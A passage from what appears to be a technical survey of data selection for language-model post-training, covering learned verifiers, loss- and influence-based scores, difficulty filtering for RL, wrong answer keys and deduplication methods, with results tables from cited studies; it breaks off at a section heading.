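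Tests are often unavailable because many code repositories are hard to install and run. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) replaces running tests with a trained verifier. The verifier takes a bug report, the known fix and a candidate fix, and generates two to four questions, such as where in the code the change should take effect. Separate agents search the repository for answers. The verifier then gives a score between 0 and 1, computed from the probabilities of its two possible verdicts. On fixes from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, it ranked a correct fix above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4 used as a judge. The method only works for problems that already have a known fix.

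Zeng and colleagues used the verifier to pick 4,000 of 16,000 coding-agent traces, and trained copies of one 9-billion-parameter model on different sets. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs.

| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 traces | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
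| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| 4,000 chosen by the verifier | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 collected with full test environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

The random set is a useful control because it separates the effect of choosing well from the effect of training on less. The verifier's selection beat the random one by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points. The gap on Verified is 12 tasks out of 500 and could be due to chance, but this is less likely because the verifier's selection won on all three benchmarks. On Multilingual, the random set also beat the full one by three points, so nearly half of the selected set's gain over the full set may have come from using fewer traces. The last row reflects more than filtering, because its traces came from agents that could run the repository's software while they worked.

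The table also shows that SFT helped this model little on Verified. Training on the best selection raised the score by only one point, and training on the full set lowered it.

### Scores from the model's own loss

The signals described so far depend only on the example. A loss-based score also depends on the model being trained, so an example can be worth keeping for one model and useless for another.

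Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the prompt helps the model to predict the answer:

IFD = (loss on the answer, given the prompt) / (loss on the answer alone)

Both losses are averages per token. If the model has a loss of 2.0 on an answer alone and 0.8 with the prompt, the IFD is 0.4, and the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict. If the prompt only lowers the loss from 1.5 to 1.35, the IFD is 0.9. An IFD above 1 means that the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together.

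Li and colleagues first gave the model some experience of instructions by training it for one epoch on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of prompts. They then scored the whole pool by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), dropped examples scoring above 1 and kept the top 5% or 10% of the rest. The method is still in use. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes keeping the top tenth of examples by IFD, about 1.75 million, for a Thai–English translation model.

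The weakness of the score is that the most valued examples score nearly the same as the rejected ones. An IFD of 0.97 can mean that the instruction is demanding or that the answer has almost nothing to do with its prompt, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The results were mixed even in the original experiments. In a human comparison over 100 prompts, a model trained on 5% of Alpaca beat one trained on all of it by 49 wins to 26. With 10% of WizardLM, a higher-quality set, the margin was only 37 to 31. MMLU scores fell in both cases, from 41.7 to 36.5 with Alpaca and from 37.8 to 33.1 with WizardLM. In *AlpaGasus*, people also preferred answers from a model that did worse on MMLU.

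Later comparisons suggest that the quality of the pool matters a great deal. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares a new method with IFD and several others, selecting 10,000 examples with each. The new method had the best average every time, though papers usually report the best results for the methods they introduce. Its advantage was greatest on noisy pools, and on one of these it beat training on all the data by 4.9 points with a Llama 3 model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that selected subsets improved knowledge and answer quality, but that the full data remained best on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable constraints. This is probably because a model needs to see many kinds of constraint to learn to obey them, and a small subset contains fewer kinds.

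Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, used the loss for another purpose. Their filter skips examples that the model has already learned, so that SFT leaves it better prepared for RL. It works during training:

1. Before training, record the starting model's average loss per token on every answer.
2. At each step, compute the current loss on the answers in the batch and subtract the starting loss.
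3. Skip a set fraction of the batch, choosing the answers whose loss has fallen furthest, and train on the rest.

If the loss on one answer has fallen from 1.2 to 0.5 and the loss on another from 1.5 to 1.4, the filter skips the first answer. The skipped answer stays in the dataset and can return in a later batch.

The aim is to raise pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, even if pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, falls. For example, on a set of two problems, a model that solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other has a pass@1 of 45% and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves each 30% of the time has a lower pass@1, 30%, but a pass@16 of 99.7%. RL can teach the second model something about both problems, but it has no correct answers to reward on the problem the first model never solves.

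Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on four maths and coding datasets and compared their filter with ordinary SFT in 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Pass@16 rose in 15 of them, by as much as 16.8 points, while pass@1 (single-answer accuracy) rose in nine and fell in nine. They then ran the same RL on both sets of models, and those trained with the filter finished 1.2 to 3.9 points higher on pass@1 in all five settings tested. In the three coding settings, the models trained with the filter had started RL with the lower pass@1, so a developer choosing an SFT model by that measure would have chosen the one that finished lower after RL.

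This filter does not protect against bad data. If an answer is wrong and the model is slow to learn it, the answer's loss stays high and the filter keeps it in the training data, while skipping good answers that the model has already learned. Developers would need to check that answers are correct before using the filter.

### Influence on a chosen task

An influence estimate comes closest to the question a developer wants answered. It takes a pool of candidates and a few examples of the target task, and predicts how much a training step on each candidate would lower the loss on the target. For a small step of size η on candidate z, the change in the loss on target example z′ is approximately

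−η · ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase the loss fastest. When the two gradients point the same way, learning the candidate also helps with the target.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, made this practical for language models. They first trained a small add-on to the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a copy after each. For each copy, they computed the update each candidate would cause and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They then measured the angle between this update and the target's gradient, because the dot product strongly favours short answers, whose gradients are larger. They summed the results across the four copies and kept the top 5% of candidates.

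Influence estimates can find useful examples that don't resemble the target on the surface. When the target was a Bengali question about a passage, methods based on word overlap or text similarity picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while the influence estimate picked an English example of answering a question from a passage.

Across three models and three benchmarks, the selected 5% beat a random 5% by between 0.6 and 3.7 points when the same model was used for selection and training. The selected 5% also beat the full pool of 270,000 examples in five of the nine cases. Nearly all of the advantage over random selection depended on the initial training. With gradients from the untouched base model, the selection averaged 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method.

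Xia and colleagues list several limits of the method. A lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, and averaging the gradient over a long answer loses detail. The method also scores each example separately, so two copies of a helpful example both rank near the top, although the second adds little. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, far more compute than a rule-based filter needs.

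The advantage may also shrink as more examples are selected. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares several ways of using these gradients to select between 500 and 10,000 examples. Picking the best match for each target example in turn worked best for small selections, but its advantage generally shrank as the selection grew. With a different pool, Dolci Instruct, no selection method showed a consistent pattern. Developers with a narrow task who can use only a few hundred examples have the most to gain from influence estimates, but they would still need to test them on their own data pool.

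## Selecting examples by difficulty

A model learns little from a correct, well-written example if it already gives that answer every time. In RL, it learns nothing from a prompt it never solves, because none of its answers earns a reward. Difficulty filters are meant to keep the examples in between, or at least to drop the easiest ones. Developers disagree about how hard the selected examples should be.

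### Four measures of difficulty

One measure of difficulty is the number of things a prompt asks for. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label the user's intentions in each message. ChatGPT made up the labels itself and produced more than 100,000. The team dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged those that differed only in form or meant nearly the same, which left about 6,600. They treat prompts with more labels as more complex.

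They then pooled 306,044 examples with an average of 4.5 labels each and selected 6,000. Their program goes through the pool from most labels to fewest, taking each example that adds a label the current pass has not covered. When it reaches the end, it starts a new pass with no labels covered. The 6,000 examples averaged 16.6 labels each. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, while Vicuna, built on the same base model with about 125,000 examples, scored 6.39. The GPT-4 judge's scores varied by about that much between runs, so the small set did about as well as the large one.

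To isolate the effect of complexity, Lu and colleagues built ten sets of 6,000 examples. Each set covered every label, but the average number of labels per example ranged from 6.7 to 16.6 across the sets. Scores generally rose with this average, though not reliably between sets with similar averages. All ten sets beat a random one, but the random set covered only 72% of the labels, so the difference could come from variety as well as complexity. The number of labels also grows with the length of a conversation, because ChatGPT labelled every user message separately.

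A model judge can rate difficulty directly. For Llama 3, Meta measured difficulty by having a Llama model label the intentions in each prompt and rate the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a variation, a difficulty classifier trained on a judge's comparisons between questions. These ratings describe how hard a question looks in general, so a judge may rate multiplying two six-digit numbers as trivial even when a small model can't do it.

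The pass rate measures difficulty for a particular model, and the estimate is rough when the sample is small. *NebulaExp-8B* describes using five answers per prompt for maths and instruction following. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five answers are wrong and the prompt looks impossible.

Open-ended prompts have no single correct answer, so a developer can't calculate a pass rate for them. The developer can instead score several answers with a reward model and calculate the variance of the scores. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero for prompts the model always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time.

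| Measure | What it takes | Must developers recompute it as the model learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of intentions | A labelling model | No |
| Judge's rating | A model judge | No |
| Pass rate | Several answers from the policy and a checker | Yes |
| Spread of reward scores | Several answers from the policy and a reward model | Yes |

Some developers take pass rates from another model and never update them. Such a pass rate works like a judge's rating, because it stays the same however much the policy improves. (For preference pairs, difficulty usually means how close the two answers are in quality, which is a separate matter.)

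### Why RL favours medium difficulty

Most of the RL methods below build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, and answer i receives the credit

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This credit equals the one used in Olmo 3 divided by the spread of the group's rewards, so a group whose rewards are all equal still contributes nothing.

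Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and its answers are independent. All G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes exclude each other, so the probability of a wasted group is their sum, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) also states:

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
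| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups waste fewer prompts but take more compute. In the *NebulaExp-8B* ablations, raising the group size from 5 to 10 increased the average benchmark score from 60.24 to 61.11 and lengthened training by about 70%.

Groups with mixed results also differ in how much they contribute. With one right answer in eight, the right answer gets a credit of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so the absolute values add up to 5.3. With four right answers, every credit is +1 or −1, and the total is 8. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient for a prompt can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, which peaks at a pass rate of one half. This is only an upper limit, so a balanced group can still produce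 a small or useless update. The total credit also falls slowly as the pass rate moves away from one half, since a group with one right answer in eight still has two thirds of the maximum total. Most of the benefit of filtering therefore probably comes from avoiding groups with no signal, and much less from aiming for a pass rate of exactly one half.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion by another route, but their proof has a flaw. They look at the KL divergence of the starting policy from the best possible policy under the usual goal of reward minus a KL penalty. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is exactly

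log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

where β is the strength of the penalty. They state that it is never less than p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is highest at p = 0.5. The second formula is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a lower bound. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exact divergence is 4.3 nats, while the supposed minimum is 12.5. The exact divergence then peaks near p = 0.1, at 6.7 nats. With a weak penalty, then, the policy has furthest to go on prompts that it rarely solves, although a group of eight answers to such a prompt will be all wrong 43% of the time. Medium prompts give the most dependable signal, and harder ones may offer more to learn if the developer can afford to find the rare correct answers.

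### Filtering before training and during it

The simplest approach is to measure pass rates once with the starting model and drop the prompts with the highest and lowest rates, but these measurements soon go out of date during training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, and the share of prompts for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising. These prompts took up places in each batch without affecting the update, so each update drew on fewer and fewer prompts and became noisier.

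Their remedy, dynamic sampling, filters at every step:

1. Draw prompts and generate 16 answers to each with the current policy.
2. Discard every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.
3. Repeat until the batch contains 512 prompts with mixed results.
4. Update the policy on this batch and start again.

Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes that together raised plain GRPO's score from 30 to 50. But Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling after the other four changes, and it might have added more or less by itself.

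The method needs extra answers. If half the prompts give uniform results, the developer has to generate twice as many answers to fill a batch. Yu and colleagues found that total training time barely changed, partly because the model needed fewer steps, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the extra computation as heavy. Both can be right, because extra short answers add little time when every step has to wait for a few very long ones anyway, but they add more when the GPUs are already busy.

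Bae and colleagues compared filtering before training with filtering during it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The average was 20.2 with SFT alone and 26.3 with plain GRPO. Filtering beforehand by the starting model's own pass rates also gave 26.3. Using pass rates from a stronger 7-billion-parameter model instead gave 28.4, perhaps because this kept more of the prompts that the small model would be ready for later. Bae and colleagues report that filtering during training, which kept prompts within a band around a pass rate of one half, gave average gains of 4.2 points with this model and 4.5 with a larger one.

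Some of these differences are within the noise. On AIME, one of the benchmarks, a single question is worth 3.3 points. In another run, Bae and colleagues filtered out only the prompts with no correct answers, and the average fell to 24.9, even though those prompts give no signal and dropping them should not have hurt. The gains from the balanced filter are larger than this drop, though not by a huge margin.

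Later methods are designed to avoid generating answers that the filter will discard. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* describes an estimator, updated during training, that predicts each prompt's pass rate before the policy answers it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys several alternatives. GRESO makes a similar prediction from a prompt's earlier rewards in training. Prompt Replay stores prompts that recently gave a strong signal and mixes them with new ones, always generating fresh answers. PODS generates more answers than it needs and trains on the subset with the most varied rewards.

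Other methods generate more answers to hard prompts or give more credit to the correct ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that because dynamic sampling generates the same number of answers for every prompt, it nearly always discards the hardest prompts and confines training to a narrow band of medium difficulty. It proposes generating more answers for harder prompts. Similarly, in *GDEPO* (2026), the policy keeps answering the same prompt until it gets one answer right or reaches a limit. At a pass rate of 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 34% with eight answers and 81% with 32. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a version of DAPO that increases the credit for rare correct answers to hard prompts.

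It is hard to say which of these methods is best. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* points out that existing comparisons seem to use a fixed number of prompts per step and a single learning rate. Replacing empty groups with useful ones makes each update stronger, much as a higher learning rate would, so tuning the learning rate without any filter might produce part of the reported gain.

### Llama 4's removal of easy data

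Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports much heavier filtering by difficulty. Meta used Llama models to judge its SFT data and removed more than half of it as easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. Meta attributes that larger cut to a need for "quality and efficiency" and doesn't specify how much of the removed data was easy.

During RL, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium to high difficulty. For Behemoth, Meta estimated difficulty from the policy's answers, moved to harder prompts as training went on, and dropped prompts that gave no learning signal.

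Meta said it removed easy SFT data because SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly and limit exploration during RL, which hurts reasoning, coding and maths in particular. If a model has learned to answer in one fixed way, its sampled answers will resemble each other, leaving few alternatives for RL to reinforce. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no ablation. Meta credits harder RL prompts with a "step change in performance" but gives no figure. It also changed the whole pipeline to light SFT, then RL, then light DPO, so the published results can't isolate the effect of removing easy data.

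Malladi and colleagues found that models did better after RL when SFT skipped answers they had already learned. This offers some support for Meta's approach, but the study's filter followed the model's own progress, while Meta relied on a judge's ratings of what was easy. The two criteria may select quite different examples.

### NebulaExp's comparisons

ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company behind *NebulaExp-8B*, published some of the comparisons that Meta left out. For its reasoning model, it used the SFT model to sort RL prompts into easy, medium and hard, and kept 8,000 medium ones from a pool of 200,000. Half were instruction-following tasks, a quarter were maths, and the rest were split equally between science and code. After two passes over this set, the average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 73.88 to 75.17. Most of the gain came from a 4.55-point rise on a science test,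 while one of the three maths scores fell by 1.6 points.

Training the reasoning model on 8,000 medium-difficulty prompts produced a small gain, but ZTE did not train it on easy or hard prompts for comparison, so the result does not show that medium was the best choice. A separate experiment compared difficulties on ZTE's instruction model. Each run used 10,000 prompts in maths, code and instruction following, and the average score covers 11 benchmarks.

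| Prompts kept | Average | MATH-500 (maths) | IFEval (instructions) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.89 | 89.40 | 76.89 | 23.65 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 60.24 | 91.00 | 79.85 | 23.95 |
| Pass rate from 0.5 to below 1 | 59.44 | 91.80 | 80.22 | 19.16 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 0.5 | 60.74 | 90.20 | 78.37 | 25.45 |
| Easier prompts first, then harder | 60.41 | 91.60 | 78.56 | 24.25 |

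The harder prompts gave the best average and the easier ones the worst, but the gap is only 1.3 points, and LiveCodeBench accounts for 44% of it. The coding result is also the hardest to interpret. ZTE measured the pass rate of each code prompt from just two answers, so the rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The harder set required a rate above 0 and below 0.5, so no code prompt should have qualified, yet *NebulaExp-8B* describes the experimental data as 30% code. Two answers are also too few to reliably filter out prompts that the model never or always solves, because a prompt it solves half the time has a 50% chance of appearing to be one or the other.

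The easier prompts gave the best scores on MATH-500 and IFEval, so the right difficulty depends partly on what the developer wants to improve. In its final run for the instruction model, ZTE removed only prompts at the two extremes of difficulty and kept the easier ones, although the harder set had done best in the comparison. All five averages in the table are below the 60.99 of ZTE's final SFT model. If the experiments started from that model, none of these selections improved its average, but the run with groups of ten (61.11) and the full run on 53,000 prompts (61.85) did.

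ZTE tested difficulty in SFT as well. From 150,000 maths examples, it built easy, medium and hard sets of 75,000 each, so the sets must overlap. A base model trained on the hard set averaged 43.1 on six benchmarks, against 40.4 with the medium set and 39.6 with the easy one. On AIME 2024, the model scored 48.3 with the hard set and 36.3 with the easy set, but it did slightly better with the easy set on MATH-500, which has simpler problems. Training on the 75,000 examples with the longest reasoning gave a higher average than any of the difficulty-based sets, at 46.6. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so part of the benefit of hard SFT data may come from showing the model more steps.

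### When low scores don't mean hard prompts

For open-ended conversation, developers have to infer difficulty from a reward model. A common rule is to treat the prompts whose answers get the lowest average reward as the hardest, but this can be badly misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In Meta's data, the rule over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The reward model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so the rule was partly selecting for length. Reward scores are also a poor way to rank a whole pool, because they aren't comparable across prompts.

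Nie and colleagues therefore sampled several answers to each prompt and gave priority to prompts with a high variance in reward. A constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt doesn't change the variance, so this method removes that bias. But if the reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on romantic prompts as on others, their variance will be four times as high, and the filter will still favour them. Scores can also vary because some answers are longer or contain more emojis.

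High variance identifies prompts that the model sometimes answers much better than at other times, and GRPO can learn from these prompts. This isn't quite the same as difficulty, because variance is low when the model's answers are all equally bad, just as it is when they are all equally good. Nie and colleagues tested several of their other choices on real users but report no such test of selecting by variance. Elsewhere in the paper, they list low reward as a second reason to select a prompt.

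### Hard prompts and wrong answer keys

A prompt can also look hard because its answer key is wrong. In a pool of 1,000 maths problems, for example, 20 might have wrong keys, and the model might solve 90% of the other 980 at least once. That would leave 98 problems that are too hard for the model, plus the 20 with wrong keys if none of its answers happens to match them. Wrong keys would make up 2% of the whole pool but 17% of the unsolved problems. As the model improves, it solves more of the 98 but none of the 20, so the share of wrong keys among the unsolved problems grows.

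In GRPO, a wrong answer key does no direct harm as long as no sampled answer matches it, because every reward is zero. Dynamic sampling drops such prompts. Methods that give extra attempts to unsolved prompts are more vulnerable to wrong keys, since they use the most compute on problems that have no reachable solution. If one answer in a group of 16 does match the wrong key, its advantage is +3.9, almost four times that of a correct answer in a group where half the answers are correct. A method that increases the advantage of rare successes would reinforce the mistake even more strongly.

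SFT has no such protection, because the model learns whatever answer the example contains. In *NebulaExp-8B*, ZTE selected 100,000 examples for length and high IFD, two properties that tend to favour demanding examples, and then found that 7.1% of the answers failed verification. Removing them raised the score on AIME 2025 from 22.1 to 29.2 and on AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 32.5, while MATH-500 fell by 0.6. A wrong answer in a training example is a different fault from a wrong answer key, but selecting for difficulty can bring in both.

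This seems to contradict Ahmad and colleagues, whose coding model got worse when they trained it only on correct solutions. But their filter removed two thirds of the data, including many of the harder problems, while ZTE's removed only one example in fourteen. A correctness check is therefore safest when the developer also tracks how many hard problems it removes.

When the policy never solves a problem, a developer can give the problem to several stronger models and compare their answers. If the models agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If they agree with the key, the problem is sound but too hard for the policy at present, so it is worth keeping for later. If their answers all differ, the problem may be very hard or badly worded, and someone has to read it.

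## Removing duplicates and near-duplicates

Filters that score examples one at a time let copies through, and training on those copies wastes compute and gives the copied examples extra weight. Deduplication compares examples with each other and removes those that add little to the ones already kept. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a copy.

### Three ways to find a match

The simplest method computes a hash of each example, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. CuratorKIT, an open-source curation library (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), hashes the prompt and answer together for SFT, the prompt and both answers for preference pairs, and the prompt and every sampled answer for RL records. This method therefore keeps SFT examples that have the same question but different answers, as well as any examples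 that differ by a single word.

To find texts that differ only slightly, a program can break each one into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters, and divide the number of n-grams two texts share by the number of distinct n-grams across both. If one number changes in the middle of a 100-word maths problem, the two versions share 95 of 101 distinct three-word runs, an overlap of 0.94.

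MinHash estimates this overlap with little computation. It hashes all of a text's n-grams and records the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their overlap J, so the share of matches across 100 hash functions is a fair estimate of J. To avoid comparing every pair, the program can split the 100 values into 20 bands of five and compare two texts only if they match on all five values in at least one band. The chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − J^5)^20, which is over 99.9% at an overlap of 0.85 and about 5% at 0.3.

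MinHash misses paraphrases, which share few n-grams. It can also remove prompts that share a template but ask for different things. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, gives this as the reason for using embeddings instead. Its prompts were written by language models, which often reuse the same phrasing.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Embeddings can match paraphrases, and translations if the model knows both languages. They are less reliable at detecting small changes that alter the meaning, such as a different number or an added "not". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) compared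 programming problems from two benchmarks with Olmo 3's training data. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were the same problem.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What it wrongly removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical text | Any change of wording | Almost nothing |
| N-grams and MinHash | Small edits, shared passages | Paraphrases and translations | Different tasks in the same template |
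| Embeddings | Paraphrases, some translations | Copies that the embedding model places far apart | Related tasks with different answers |

Similarity thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another, because scores are distributed differently in each model. CuratorKIT's default threshold is 0.92, while *Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports a threshold of 0.3, chosen by hand. That would be very low for a similarity, so it may be a distance, equivalent to a similarity of 0.7. Either way, a developer has to read pairs on both sides of the threshold before trusting it.

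### Llama 3's algorithm

Comparing every pair of embeddings soon becomes impractical as a dataset grows, because a million dialogues make about 500 billion pairs. SemDeDup (2023) first groups the embeddings into clusters, then compares only examples in the same cluster. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, that leaves about 500 million pairs. From each set of near-copies, SemDeDup keeps the one furthest from the centre of the cluster.

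Meta built on this method for Llama 3 but let quality and difficulty decide which copy to keep:

1. Compute an embedding of each complete dialogue with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and group the dialogues into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, sort the dialogues by quality score times difficulty score, highest first.
3. Go down the list. For each dialogue, find its highest cosine similarity to any dialogue already kept from the cluster.
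4. Keep the dialogue if that similarity is below the threshold, and drop it otherwise.

Suppose a cluster contains dialogues A, B, C and D, with scores of 9, 6, 6 and 4. The similarities are 0.95 for A and B, 0.70 for A and C, 0.60 for A and D, 0.80 for B and C, 0.75 for B and D, and 0.92 for C and D.

| Dialogue | Score | Highest similarity to a kept dialogue | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
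| A | 9 | none kept yet | keep | keep |
| B | 6 | 0.95, to A | drop | drop |
| C | 6 | 0.70, to A | keep | keep |
| D | 4 | 0.92, to C | drop | keep |

The algorithm compares each dialogue only with those it has kept, so B's similarity to C and D doesn't affect the result. The result depends on the order of processing. Starting from the lowest score with a threshold of 0.90 would keep D and B, the lower-scoring dialogue in each similar pair.

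If quality and difficulty are both scored from 1 to 3, their product can take only six values, so sorting a large cluster by it will produce many ties, and the choice between tied copies is arbitrary. A mediocre answer to a hard prompt (2 × 3) also ties with an excellent answer to a moderately hard one (3 × 2).

Clustering and embedding can also cause errors. Near-duplicates that fall into different clusters are never compared, which is why the *Fine-T2I* pipeline made a second pass across its 128 groups. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, less than the average length of Llama 3's SFT examples, so Meta must have truncated or split many dialogues. If it truncated them, two conversations with the same opening could look like duplicates even if they later diverged. Meta did not publish its similarity threshold.

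### Selecting for coverage

DEITA, a 2023 method that Meta cites, uses nearly the same greedy rule to build a small dataset. It ranks examples by the product of their complexity and quality scores, then goes down the list, skipping any that are too similar to those already selected, until it reaches a fixed limit, such as 6,000 examples. With a threshold of 0.94 and a limit of two dialogues, it would select A and C and stop before reaching D. When the pool is much larger than the limit, DEITA therefore excludes most examples because their scores are too low and relatively few because they are near-duplicates.

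Other methods put variety first. Greedy k-centre selection starts with one example and repeatedly adds whichever is least similar to everything selected so far. Starting from A, it would choose D next, even though D has the lowest score. This gives broad coverage, but it also picks up broken or bizarre examples, which tend to be unlike everything else, so the pool needs cleaning first.

Selection can also trade variety against quality without a cut-off. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds up three terms for each candidate: an estimate of how much the model would learn from it, a quality score, and 1 minus its highest similarity to the examples already selected. If the scores above, divided by 9, stand in for the first two terms, the method would take A, then C, then B, because B's better score outweighs its closeness to A. A strict threshold of 0.94 would exclude B and take D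 instead.

In tests on models that read images, Sun and colleagues trained on a selected 5% of a general instruction set called Vision-Flan and got 100.8% of the full set's average performance, compared with 93.0% for a random 5%. Much of the full set was evidently redundant for that model, as far as the benchmarks could measure. The complete formula also did better than versions with terms removed, but most of the gain over random selection could still come from the other two terms.

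### Whether it improves the trained model

The best controlled test in post-training comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who studied SFT data for reasoning. They tried no deduplication, exact deduplication and fuzzy deduplication, which removes questions whose text is similar. They combined each with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question from a stronger model. Every training set had 31,600 examples, and every run started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. These are the results for science questions, averaged over eight benchmarks in maths, code and science:

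| Deduplication | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Fuzzy | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Stricter deduplication made no consistent difference. It seemed to lower the score with one answer per question and may have raised it slightly with 16, but most of the differences are about as large as the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5. The results for code also varied little. For maths, exact deduplication with four answers per question scored highest. In their final dataset, Guha and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the maths and science questions but not from the code questions.

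More surprisingly, the number of questions mattered little. Training on 1,975 questions with 16 answers each gave scores as good as training on 31,600 questions with one answer each, though both sets contain 31,600 examples. Guha and colleagues suggest that varied questions may add little on these benchmarks when the answers are varied enough.

Adding more sources made results worse. A mix of the two best sources of coding questions averaged 41.3, while a mix of the best 16 averaged 36.4. Each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the drop isn't evidence against variety itself, but it suggests that developers shouldn't accept weaker data for the sake of variety. None of these experiments tested deduplication with embeddings, so they don't directly support or undermine what Meta did.

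Most of the other evidence comes from pre-training. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of web text with and without MinHash deduplication. Deduplication generally helped, but how much varied widely by language. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trains a small model for manufacturing text, found no benefit from deduplicating 512-token chunks instead of whole documents, or from using a more aggressive method. Both ManufactuBERT comparisons used one benchmark and a shortened training run.

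There are good reasons to doubt that pre-training results on deduplication apply to post-training. Web crawls contain the same page many times, and *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) removed 11.6% of its pre-training tokens as duplicates, mostly because several of its sources came from the same crawl. Developers also usually train on SFT data for two or three passes. With two passes, removing one of two identical examples makes only a modest difference, because the model still sees that text twice instead of four times.

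### Repeating examples on purpose

Developers who remove duplicates often add repetition back later. The Olmo 3 team included up to 16 answers per prompt, and Meta repeated its best sources for Llama 3. Olmo 3's largest SFT source, a set of maths problems from OpenThoughts, has 752,997 examples but only about 47,000 different problems, with 16 answers each. Deduplication is still useful because removing accidental copies lets developers choose how much weight each prompt or source gets in training.

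The order of deduplication and answer generation matters. If a developer generates 16 answers to each prompt and then deduplicates by prompt alone, only one answer per prompt survives. Guha and colleagues avoided this by deduplicating the prompts before generating answers.

The limits of useful repetition are better studied in pre-training than in post-training. For MobileLLM-R2, Meta used each source at most four times, citing evidence that further repeats soon add little. The Olmo 3 team allowed up to seven copies of its best web pages. The *FineWeb2* pipeline removes duplicates and then repeats some documents, based partly on how many copies each originally had. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone did little. Developers can't use these limits to decide how often to repeat an SFT example, because a set of a few million examples is far easier to memorise than a web crawl.

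### When a similar prompt is still useful

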